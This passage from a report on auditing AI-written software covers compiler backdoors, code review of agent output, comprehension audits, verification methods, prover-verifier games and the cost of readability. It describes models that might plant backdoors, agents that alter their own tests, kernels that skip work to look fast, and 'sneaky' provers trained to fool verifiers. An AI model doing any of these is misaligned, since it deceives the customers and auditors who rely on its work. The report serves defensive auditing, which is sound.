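The comparison works only if the compiler that S describes always gives the same output for the same input. T can be slow, and it can even contain a backdoor, provided the backdoor doesn't affect these compilations. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the auditor can choose T long after the attack. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately malicious Lisp compiler, which failed the comparison. Other developers later used the method on GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a starting point for building a whole system from source, and got identical files on three Linux distributions. Wheeler considers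 this only limited reassurance, because all three used versions of GCC and shared many other components.

A compiler that passes this test may still be malicious, but then the malicious part is in its source, where people can find it. A new language designed for AI may have only one compiler, and if that compiler is written in the language it compiles, someone has to write a second one before anyone can run the test. This may no longer be much of an obstacle, since AI agents can write compilers, and one used only to check another can be crude as long as it is correct. The auditor would still need some reason to think that the model had not put the same backdoor in both.

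### Who reads the readable code

Access to the source can help auditors a great deal once they can rely on it to describe the program. In about 1994, a developer at Borland added a hidden account to the company's InterBase database, with the username "politically" and the password "correct". The account gave complete control of the database, and customers could not remove it. It remained in every release for years while the source was secret. Borland published the source in July 2000, and outside developers found the account within six months.

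Readable code can also mislead its readers. In 2003 someone tried to slip two lines into Linux that seemed to check whether a user was the administrator. In C, "==" compares two values, while "=" sets the first to the second. The attacker had written "=", so the code would have made the user the administrator. Developers examined the lines and found the problem only after the project's tools flagged a change with no matching record.

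Many developers think AI makes this problem worse, because models write tidy code whether or not it is correct. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads on code review by the claims in them, then built a theory from the result by hand. One proposition is that polished code makes people review less thoroughly and miss more. One developer complained of senior colleagues "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Another problem is that nobody can explain why the code is written as it is, since no person had a reason for writing it that way. Reviewers who distrust AI code are thought to read more slowly and catch more.

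These are opinions, and language models may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues offer the propositions for others to test. The study comes closest to testing them in its analysis of GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they become part of a project. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests from people. So people seem to have become less willing to accept agents' code unseen. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if these reviews count as independent, and less if they don't.

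Bodkin and colleagues measured how much reviewers write about code by comparing pull requests from the first quarter of 2024, before agents were common, with those up to June 2026, across 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a human review, much the same as before. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the rate fell from about 50% to less than 30%, though it fell less among projects that were active throughout the period.

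Comments per line changed more, falling to 36% of the 2024 rate on pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% on the others. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code rose to 2.83 times what it had been. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments per contributor as before, so reviewers are apparently writing about as much as they did, spread over nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has fewer faults, so this is weak evidence that people understand it less.

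### Examining the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit to test directly whether people at the leading AI companies understand their work. It resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new component or a completed experiment, and studies it. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting, which might last 90 minutes, where they must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. At least one person must have understood each important aspect when they approved the work.

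If the group fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until someone understands it. After repeated failures, the unit can lose its authority to release anything. The proposal doesn't require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

A small number of these audits could reveal a general decline. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of picking at least one that would. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. But one project is enough to hide a backdoor, and if only one in 1,000 contains code nobody has understood, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of picking it. The auditors would therefore also have to choose projects by risk.

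No company has tried the scheme. Staff could cram for the meeting, and auditors who depend on a company for access might be reluctant to fail it. A developer could also explain a program's design perfectly but overlook a single "=". Even so, the scheme addresses whether developers understand their code, which a rule about source code can't. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said he had reviewed every line of a feature and "they looked legit", but he had released it in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier.

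### An operator who could not read the source

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, October 2026) describes how a woman with no training in software engineering had coding agents build the system that runs a healthcare practice, including its scheduling and payroll. The source was available and presumably legible to a software engineer, but nobody responsible for the system could read it. The woman tried each feature in a private copy of the system and personally approved every release. For everything she couldn't see, she relied on tests, monitors and separate agents that reviewed the code.

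Some of this evidence turned out to be wrong:

- Several monitors reported on backups by checking that certain steps had taken place. They didn't establish that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running, and no failure appeared anywhere.
- A report worked out its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks fail to run and 87 of the rest pass, such a report shows 97%.
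- A monitor mistook a long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The documented failures are in monitors and reports. Ferris and Bonilla call the reviewing agents fallible too, but give no comparable example. The reviewers couldn't see the conversation in which the code was written, but they came from the same family of Claude models as the agent that wrote it, so they may have shared its weaknesses. The study also covers only one operator and one system, and it can't establish how safe that system was.

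The operator's best answer was to test her tests by having the agents deliberately recreate a fault and checking that the corresponding test failed. Her checks also covered 69 of 84 items drawn from established security standards, although nobody had consulted those standards when creating the checks.

### The case for verification over readability

Some programmers conclude that code for machines should be easy to verify, even if that makes it harder to read. Mark Seemann, who blogs as ploeh, argues this in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026). He says that higher-level languages also stop programs from doing certain things, whereas people who want models to write machine code assume these languages exist only for human readers. In C, for example, a program can write past the end of a block of memory, which causes many security holes. A program that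 could make this mistake doesn't compile in a language with strict enough rules, so Seemann would trust a program in that language over one in C even if nobody read either.

He argues that a language for AI should have as many of these restrictions as possible, including ones that people would find tedious. He picked Idris as an example, partly because so few people can read it. He quotes the programmer Szymon Teżewski's advice to "optimize for verifiability, not for how easy it is to write". There is a precedent for relying on code that people don't read. Ferris and Bonilla point out that programmers stopped checking machine code by hand once compilers wrote it, and came to rely on test suites and, in some cases, proofs about the compiler. But they add that a coding agent, unlike a compiler, has to guess what its user wants and may be able to change its own tests.

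In *A Language for Agents*, Armin Ronacher argues that as code gets easier to write, there will be more of it, and understanding what it does will matter more. He would accept longer code if it were less ambiguous. He also thinks users should be able to get an explanation of what code will do, even if no person will ever see it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ronacher suggests that a function should declare what it needs from outside, such as the current time or access to a database. A compiler can enforce that declaration and a person can read it quickly, as with the functions in Zero. Seemann also concedes that no language can protect against misunderstanding what the customer wanted. Verification works best when someone can specify in advance what a program must never do.

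### Bytecode that a machine checks first

Web browsers already apply this approach to code from strangers. WebAssembly is a bytecode, a set of instructions for an imaginary processor that the browser translates for the real one. Before a browser runs a WebAssembly program, it validates it. Here is the billing function from the beginning of this report in WebAssembly. It declares that it takes three numbers of type f64, a 64-bit number with a fractional part, and returns one. The validator goes through the instructions once and keeps track of the types of the values waiting on a stack:

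```
instruction     types on the stack afterwards
local.get 0     f64              price
local.get 1     f64 f64          quantity
f64.mul         f64              net
local.tee 3     f64              copies net to slot 3
local.get 3     f64 f64
local.get 2     f64 f64 f64      rate
f64.mul         f64 f64          tax
f64.add         f64              total
```

Each multiplication or addition takes two f64 values and leaves one. A single f64 remains at the end, which matches the function's declared result, so the function passes. If the last instruction were i32.add, which adds two 32-bit integers, the validator would reject the program. The check doesn't depend on the values of the price or the rate, and it takes time roughly proportional to the length of the code.

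The design of the format rules out other problems. A jump can lead only to the start or end of a block of code that contains it. A program therefore can't jump into the middle of an instruction, and there is only one way to read the bytes. The program can reach only the memory that the browser gives it, and it has to list every outside function it calls. An auditor who sees an empty list knows that the program can't open a network connection. A Windows program's list of imports doesn't guarantee this, because the program can find other functions while it runs.

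But WebAssembly validation would pass a billing function that doubled the tax. A program can also overwrite its own data by mistake, as long as it stays within its memory.

Linux applies a stricter check to eBPF, a format for small programs that run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. People use them to filter network traffic, among other things, and a mistake there could crash the whole machine. The kernel's verifier follows the possible paths through the program and records the range of values each register could hold. Suppose a program looks up a byte in a table with 65 entries, numbered 0 to 64:

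```c
if (length > 64) return 0;
value = table[length];
```

If "length" is an unsigned 32-bit number, it can start as anything up to 4,294,967,295. After the first line it can only be between 0 and 64, so the lookup is safe and the verifier accepts it. If the comparison treats "length" as signed, the value could still be as low as −2,147,483,648, and the verifier rejects the program. Confusing signed and unsigned numbers in this way could let an attacker past a length check in a decompiled program.

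The verifier also rejects any program that it can't finish analysing within a fixed limit. Its guarantee depends on its own code being correct, and researchers have found errors in its range calculations that let an approved program take control of the machine.

### Proofs that travel with the code

WebAssembly and eBPF each check a fixed set of properties. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, allows any property that someone can state in formal logic. Take a program that adds up the n entries of a list called "a":

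```c
total = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i = i + 1) total = total + a[i];
```

Suppose the user's rule is that the program may read only entries 0 to n − 1. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The user publishes the rule.
2. The producer writes the machine code and labels each loop with an invariant, a statement that is true whenever the program reaches the loop's test. Here it is 0 ≤ i ≤ n.
3. Software turns the code, the labels and the rule into a formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the rule.
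4. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.
5. The user's software works out the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that each step of the proof follows from the ones before.

The formula in this case has three parts. First, the invariant must hold at the start, when i is 0, and it does because a list can't have fewer than zero entries. Second, each read must be allowed, and it is because the program reads an entry only when i < n and the invariant ensures that i is at least 0. Third, the invariant must still hold after i goes up by 1, and it does because i was a whole number less than n, so i + 1 is at most n. This proof covers a list of any length, whereas a bounded checker would stop after a set number of rounds.

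The user has to trust the software that derives the formula and checks the proof, including its description of how the processor works, but not the producer, the compiler or the model that wrote the code. If someone alters the program before it reaches the user, the formula changes too and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the rule. Necula and Lee's first examples were network filters in hand-written assembly, so the method needs neither a compiler nor readable source, which makes it one of the few checks that suit machine code written directly by a model.

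Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the user's software only checks whether a given text is a valid proof of a given formula and doesn't have to analyse arbitrary programs. This check always finishes in a finite number of steps. The producer does the harder work of finding the invariant and the proof. The difference is like that between solving 3x + 7 = 10¹⁸ and checking a proposed answer, which takes one multiplication and one addition.

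If a program sends the user's passwords to a stranger only when some other program finishes, and nobody knows whether it will, the producer can't prove that the passwords are safe. A user who requires proof rejects the program without having to find out whether the other one finishes. Requiring proof also protects against a backdoor that nobody can recognise because it is obfuscated.

### 123 libraries and the choice of property

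Finding proofs used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude found bugs that made the property false, and fixed them before proving it. So a producer who uses AI to write code can plausibly also use AI to write the proofs, at least for properties like these.

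In one example from the project, proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for the RISC-V family of processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Unlike a set of tests, the proofs cover every such input. But they don't cover larger inputs, programs that run more than one thread, or programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't. A library can also give wrong answers, or send data to a stranger, without any memory error.

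A proof that a server never makes a memory error would not rule out the backdoor in lighttpd, because running a command from a request header requires no such error. To exclude the backdoor, the auditor would need proof of a different property, for example that nothing from a network message ever reaches a function that runs commands. But a web server may have legitimate features that pass part of a request to another program, and the property would have to allow those and nothing else.

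So a person still has to read the property. This is usually a better use of their time than reading the code, because the property is much shorter. There is reason to doubt the property if the model that wrote the program also wrote it. A version of the billing function that charged double would satisfy the sensible-sounding property "the total is never less than the price times the quantity". A property that begins with a condition that never occurs is true of every program.

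An auditor can test a property the way the healthcare operator tested her tests, by planting a backdoor in a copy of the program and asking for a new proof that the property holds. If the producer's model can still supply a valid proof, the property doesn't exclude that backdoor, and the auditor needs to ask for a stronger property.

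## What readability costs

A producer who must deliver readable code has to do extra work, and the customer may pay for it. Readable code can take more tokens to write and more time to run, and a model trained to give checkable answers can get more of them wrong. The size of these effects depends largely on whether the model has to work in the readable form or can produce it afterwards.

### Tokens spent on layout

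Programmers indent code and spread it over many lines so that people can see its structure. A C compiler ignores nearly all of this. The function that works out a bill with sales tax does exactly the same on one line:

```c
double total(double price,double quantity,double rate){double net=price*quantity;return net+net*rate;}
```

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens code layout uses in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*. They gave ten models 1,317 programming exercises in C++, C#, Java and Python, each with a piece missing from the middle. They ran each model on every exercise twice, once with normal layout and once with as little as the language allows. Minimizing the layout cut the code tokens in the prompts by an average of 24.5%. The reduction was 34.9% for Java but only 6.5% for Python, where line breaks and indentation are part of the grammar.

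Removing the code's layout lowered the share of correct completions by at most 4.2 percentage points for any combination of model and language, and none of the drops was statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 79.1% with layout and 80.0% without.

The saving is probably smaller in real projects. The same team found that layout made up 13 to 15% of the tokens in Java, C# and C++, and 4% in Python, in a sample of 100,000 files per language from a large public collection. Real files may contain more comments, which the researchers did not remove.

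Removing layout from the prompt shortened the models' output by only 2.5%. Output matters more for the bill, since GPT-4o's output tokens cost four times as much as its input tokens. An explicit instruction to leave out the layout cut GPT-4o's output by an average of 27.2%. Its accuracy stayed about the same in three of the languages but fell from 71.5% to 59.7% in Python. Given the same instruction, Gemini 1.5 also deleted spaces that the code needed, writing "staticbool" for "static bool", and its success rate in C++ dropped from 67.2% to 11.1%. Training on just 50 Java examples cut Gemini's output by 35.9% and GPT-4o's by 24.8%, with no significant change in accuracy.

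Auditors can read normally formatted code while the model works on a compact version written as one long line. Pan and colleagues built a tool that strips the layout before the model processes the code and restores it in the model's output. It takes 76 milliseconds per sample on average. In every test case, the code had the same syntax tree before and after, so a compiler would treat both versions as the same program.

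Names are harder to recover. A formatter can't determine that the "p" in an ilo program stands for a price, so the producer would have to keep a list of the full names. Software could then restore them exactly, but the auditor would still have to check that they weren't misleading.

### Training a model to be checkable

Layout is easy to add afterwards because it doesn't affect what the code does, but a model that has to explain its reasoning clearly may also have to reason differently. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family.

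The researchers first trained a model with rewards only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. People were slower and made more mistakes on solutions from later in the model's training.

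The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It works like this:

1. The researchers divide problems with known answers into two sets, one for each model.
2. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. The prover writes solutions and is told each time to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns its reward by convincing the verifier of a correct solution, a sneaky one by convincing it of a wrong solution.
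4. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's training examples. Both models then start the next round from their original state.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier scores them 3, 1, −1 and −3, for an average of 0. The first solution earns 3 if it is correct, and the second earns −1 if it is wrong. The other two each earn −1 whether or not they are correct, because they were less convincing than average. A correct but obscure solution therefore gets the same penalty as an obscure wrong one. This pushes the prover to write clearly, but it may also discourage correct methods that are hard to explain.

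If the game worked perfectly, the helpful prover would always be right and the verifier would always accept its solutions. No prover of the same kind could get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. In practice, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and far more of them were correct.

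But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the prover and 80% for the other model, a loss of 20 percentage points known as the legibility tax.

The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, the provers were weak and wrote poor explanations. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. That is another reason for an auditor not to rely on a copy of the model that wrote the code.

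The experiment used one fairly easy set of problems with known answers, so it can't establish how large the tax would be for programs. The test of whether people could spot sneaky solutions was a pilot with design flaws.

### A translator supplied by the producer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be readable, because their prover had to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a clear argument.

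Kim and Lee tried this in 2026. They trained a solver, based on the small model Llama 2 7B, only to get correct answers. A second copy of Llama became the translator, which reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new one. The translator also plays two roles. In its faithful role it has to keep the solver's answer and convince a smaller verifier. In its sneaky role it has to argue for a wrong answer, and it is shown the right one so that it knows what to avoid. These are the results on 1,024 test problems:

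| System | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Llama before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game is less fair than it looks, because the prover in that game had to write its argument without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They also didn't ask people to judge the translations, though they noticed that these generally became shorter and better organised. The experiment is good evidence that a translator can preserve accuracy, but weak evidence that people could check its output as easily as the helpful prover's.

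A translator of this kind is much like a decompiler supplied by the producer, since both turn something made without regard for readers into a version people can follow. The producer has some advantages over an auditor using Ghidra, because it can train the translator on thousands of outputs from its own solver and penalise translations that a weaker model rates as unconvincing. But it also has a motive to make its product look good.

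In this experiment, a translation counts as faithful if only the final answer matches. A decompiler held to the same standard would need to agree with the original program on just one input. If the solver guessed the answer and the translator wrote a plausible argument for it, the translation could still count as faithful.

It may not matter how a solver found the answer to a mathematics problem, because a valid argument proves the answer either way. But a translated program needs the same checks as a decompiled one, though the customer can avoid most of them by running the translation instead of the original.

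The translator requires extra computation. In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solution and its translation could each run to 2,048 tokens, so translating could double the length of the output.

### How well weaker models follow stronger ones

An auditor may want a cheap model to check an expensive one, so it helps to know which models produce reasoning that a cheap model can follow. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, from 12 open models. The traces covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

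The researchers took traces that led to correct answers and cut them off at many points. They gave each partial trace to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and asked them to finish the problem. A strong model's score is the small models' average accuracy over all the cut-off points. If the strong model skips steps that a small model needs, the score falls. These are the results for seven of the 12:

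| Strong model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

More accurate models tended to be less helpful (correlation −0.39), but there were clear exceptions. Magistral-Small was the least helpful model despite its middling accuracy. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most helpful and the third most accurate, so a model doesn't have to be hard to follow to be accurate.

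Longer traces were generally more helpful, with a correlation of 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B used 5,716 tokens on average, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B. A trace might also help by stating the answer early, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the part before the answer first appeared. The ranking stayed much the same.

In a further test, a small model, Phi-3-Mini, judged whether whole traces were right or wrong. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of wrong traces it caught. A perfect checker scores 1. On mathematics problems with a planted error, Phi-3-Mini scored 0.93 when it checked Kimi and 0.83 when it checked GPT-OSS-120B. On errors that the models had made themselves, it scored 0.80 for Kimi and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. Those errors came from problems that most of the models got wrong, so they were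 probably harder to spot.

For science questions, the link between helpfulness and checking disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length. A small model can follow a calculation line by line, but it can't verify a chemistry fact it never learned. A producer that wants its work checked with little compute should therefore spell out the logic and give the checker a source for the facts.

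These are correlations across 12 models, and no people took part. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their makers publish only summaries of the models' reasoning.

### Fast code and readable code

Speed is the usual argument for letting AI write machine code directly. The best-known early example is AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced as a system that discovers faster algorithms by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. AlphaDev worked in assembly and focused on sorting very short lists, which computers do trillions of times a day.

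In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) reported that AlphaDev had found a routine that sorts three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. The developers of LLVM's standard C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers. According to DeepMind figures quoted by ericjmorey, the library's sorting became up to 70% faster on short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

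The programmer Cassio Neri then checked whether the routine for three numbers had to be in assembly. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, wrote the same job in ordinary C. His function makes three comparisons:

```
if c < b, swap b and c
if c < a, swap a and c     now c is the largest
if b < a, swap a and b     now all three are in order
```

If the numbers are 3, 1 and 2, the first comparison changes nothing, the second gives 2, 1, 3 and the third gives 1, 2, 3. Neri compiled the function and timed it against AlphaDev's on several combinations of compiler and processor. AlphaDev's version took 1.06 to 1.29 times as long.

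The compiled C was faster than AlphaDev's program even though it was one instruction longer, at 18, so a shorter program isn't necessarily a faster one. Neri also found programs with 15 and 14 instructions, although the AlphaDev paper reported that an exhaustive search had proved that no program could do the job in fewer than 17. His timings show that the three-number routine, the simplest case, could have been written readably without losing speed, but they leave open how readable code would compare on four or five numbers.

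More recent evidence comes from GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. AI companies run these kernels constantly, so even a small gain in speed is valuable. In 2025, the benchmark KernelBench showed that kernels written by language models often failed to beat PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA tested whether models do better if they write code at a higher level. They designed a small language, μCUTLASS, whose programs are mostly 10 to 20 lines long and specify the choices that affect speed most, such as the type of number and how to divide up the data. A compiler rejects invalid combinations and generates the low-level code.

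On 59 KernelBench problems, GPT-5-mini's low-level kernels ran at 0.40 times the speed of PyTorch on average. When it used μCUTLASS, with the same number of attempts, its kernels ran at 1.27 times PyTorch's speed. This rose to 1.56 times when the agent also received an estimate of the fastest the chip could do the job.

Here the readable form was also the faster one, because the model could use its attempts for important choices instead of details. Much of the speed came from the compiler filling in templates that human experts had written for NVIDIA's chips. A model can't use μCUTLASS for a kernel that the templates don't cover. The benefit was largest for GPT-5-mini, the weakest of the three models tested. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than all three and may lose less by writing low-level code.

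Some kernels looked fast because they didn't do the work. Hari and colleagues found that, without a filter for such kernels, the reported speedups would have been inflated by as much as 1.9 times. They used the chip's limits as one check. If a chip can read 3 terabytes a second and a job requires reading 3 gigabytes, no kernel that does the whole job can finish in less than a millisecond. A model also reviewed each kernel against a description of its task. An auditor should be suspicious of any unreadable artifact whose only advantage is speed until someone has ruled out that it skips work.

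Neither example proves that every fast program has an equally fast readable version, since some tricks depend on details that a compiler controls, such as which register holds a value. But many tricks can be written in C. If a shortcut for dividing by 3 is valid only below 2³¹, for example, the source can include the shortcut with a comment stating the limit. For the few functions that need assembly, the producer can also supply a readable version, and the auditor can compare the two with random inputs or a solver.

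### Networks built to be legible

Neural networks are harder to make readable than programs because they have no source code to hand over. Researchers have instead tried to train networks whose parts have a clear meaning from the start.

One approach sets most of a network's weights to zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that as the share of zeros rises, the network becomes easier to reverse engineer but worse at its tasks. A larger network can recover some of the lost performance, but training takes substantially more computation than usual. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) concludes that such networks will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones and that it won't be feasible to train a leading model this way.

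*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, July 2026) reports a more optimistic result. It describes a language model built from units that work like simple logic. Each unit has two detectors, A and B, with values between 0 and 1. Some units calculate A × B, meaning "A and B", and others calculate A × (1 − B), meaning "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the first kind gives 0.72 and the second gives 0.18.

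A detector is easiest to read when it is close to 0 or 1, so Oskin added a penalty for values in between. At first this ruined the model. The penalty for a value v is v(1 − v), and its average can be written as:

```
average of v(1 − v) = mean × (1 − mean) − variance
```

A useful detector that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is 0. A dead detector that is always 1 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, so its penalty is also 0. The penalty therefore didn't favor useful detectors over dead ones, and most of the detectors died. In the model's feed-forward layers, which do much of its processing, only 2% were still both decisive and responsive to the text. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 153 to 240.

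Oskin then added a penalty for detectors that hardly vary, which lowered perplexity to 144. After Oskin also let each unit partly revert to an ordinary one, 78% of the feed-forward detectors were legible in this sense. Oskin reports that the model's quality was about the same as that of an ordinary model of the same design.

This result is surprising and needs repeating on a larger scale, because the model had only 125 million parameters and Oskin trained each version once. The text gives scores for the legible versions but not for the ordinary model, so it is hard to tell how close they were. Training tended to become unstable when more than about half of the units in a layer were pure logic.

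Legible detectors also don't explain everything. A standard method could name the contribution to the prediction of only 39% of the feed-forward units, and an improved method could do so for 65%. The advantage over an ordinary model was clearer for some individual predictions. After "The cat is much bigger", a version of the model predicted "than" using about 15 parts, including units that respond to words such as "longer" and "more". An ordinary model of the same size used about 1,200 parts.

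### When readability pays

To decide whether to pay for a readable form, a customer can compare its cost with what it saves. Let k be the extra cost of readability for one artifact. The other quantities are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| f | share of artifacts that someone audits |
| cR | cost of auditing the opaque form |
| cH | cost of auditing the readable form |
| p | chance that an artifact is harmful |
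| L | loss if the harm goes unnoticed |
| mR | chance that harm in the opaque form goes unnoticed |
| mL | chance that harm in the readable form goes unnoticed |

On average, an opaque artifact costs f × cR for audits and p × L × mR for harm that slips through. A readable one costs k, plus f × cH and p × L × mL. Readability is therefore cheaper overall when:

```
k < f(cR − cH) + pL(mR − mL)
```

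We can use GPT-6 Astra's average cost per binary in SRE-Bench, $13.50, as an estimate of cR. Suppose that an agent can audit the readable form for $2, that the customer audits one artifact in ten, and that audits are equally likely to miss harm in either form. The second term is then zero, and the limit is 0.1 × ($13.50 − $2), or $1.15 per artifact.

People's time can easily matter more than this. If the readable form also saves an expert one hour per audit, at $100 an hour, the limit rises by $10.

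The chances of missing harm usually differ too. They have to include the artifacts that nobody audits, where harm always goes unnoticed in this simple model. Suppose an audit of the opaque form misses 51% of backdoors, like the best model in BinaryAudit. With one artifact in ten audited, mR is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.51, or 0.951. Suppose also that one artifact in 1,000 has a backdoor and that an unnoticed one costs $100,000, so that pL is $100. The limit then depends on how much an audit of the readable form misses:

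| Backdoors missed in an audit of the readable form | mL | Value of the change in missed harm | Limit on k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31% | 0.931 | $2.00 | $3.15 |
| 51% | 0.951 | $0.00 | $1.15 |
| 61% | 0.961 | −$1.00 | $0.15 |
| 71% | 0.971 | −$2.00 | −$0.85 |

In the last row, the readable form would leave the customer worse off even if it were free. That could happen if tidy code made reviewers careless, which many developers fear. This risk is a reason to test auditors on readable code with planted backdoors before assuming that readability helps them catch more.

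Layout costs less than the limit. If a line takes ten tokens, a program of 16,900 lines, the average in SRE-Bench, costs $1.69 to write at GPT-4o's price of $10 per million output tokens. Leaving out the layout would save about 27% of that, or $0.46, and a formatter can restore it for almost nothing. A translator that reads the whole program and writes a version of the same length would cost about $2.11. That is too much if harm is equally hard to find in both forms, but worth paying in the case shown in the table's first row.

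A loss of accuracy can cost more. If each correct result is worth $10, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% costs an average of $2 per result, so it matters whether a translator can avoid the legibility tax.

Lost speed can be the largest cost because the customer pays for it every time the program runs. For a program that uses $10,000 of computing a year, a readable version that runs 1% slower costs an extra $100 a year. But someone is also more likely to audit a program that uses this much computing, and a backdoor in it could do more damage. If the customer audits every version, a missed backdoor costs $1 million, and the readable form cuts the share of backdoors missed from 51% to 31%, then the limit is $11.50 + $200, or $211.50 per version. The slower program is then worth having if the producer releases a new version at least once every two years.
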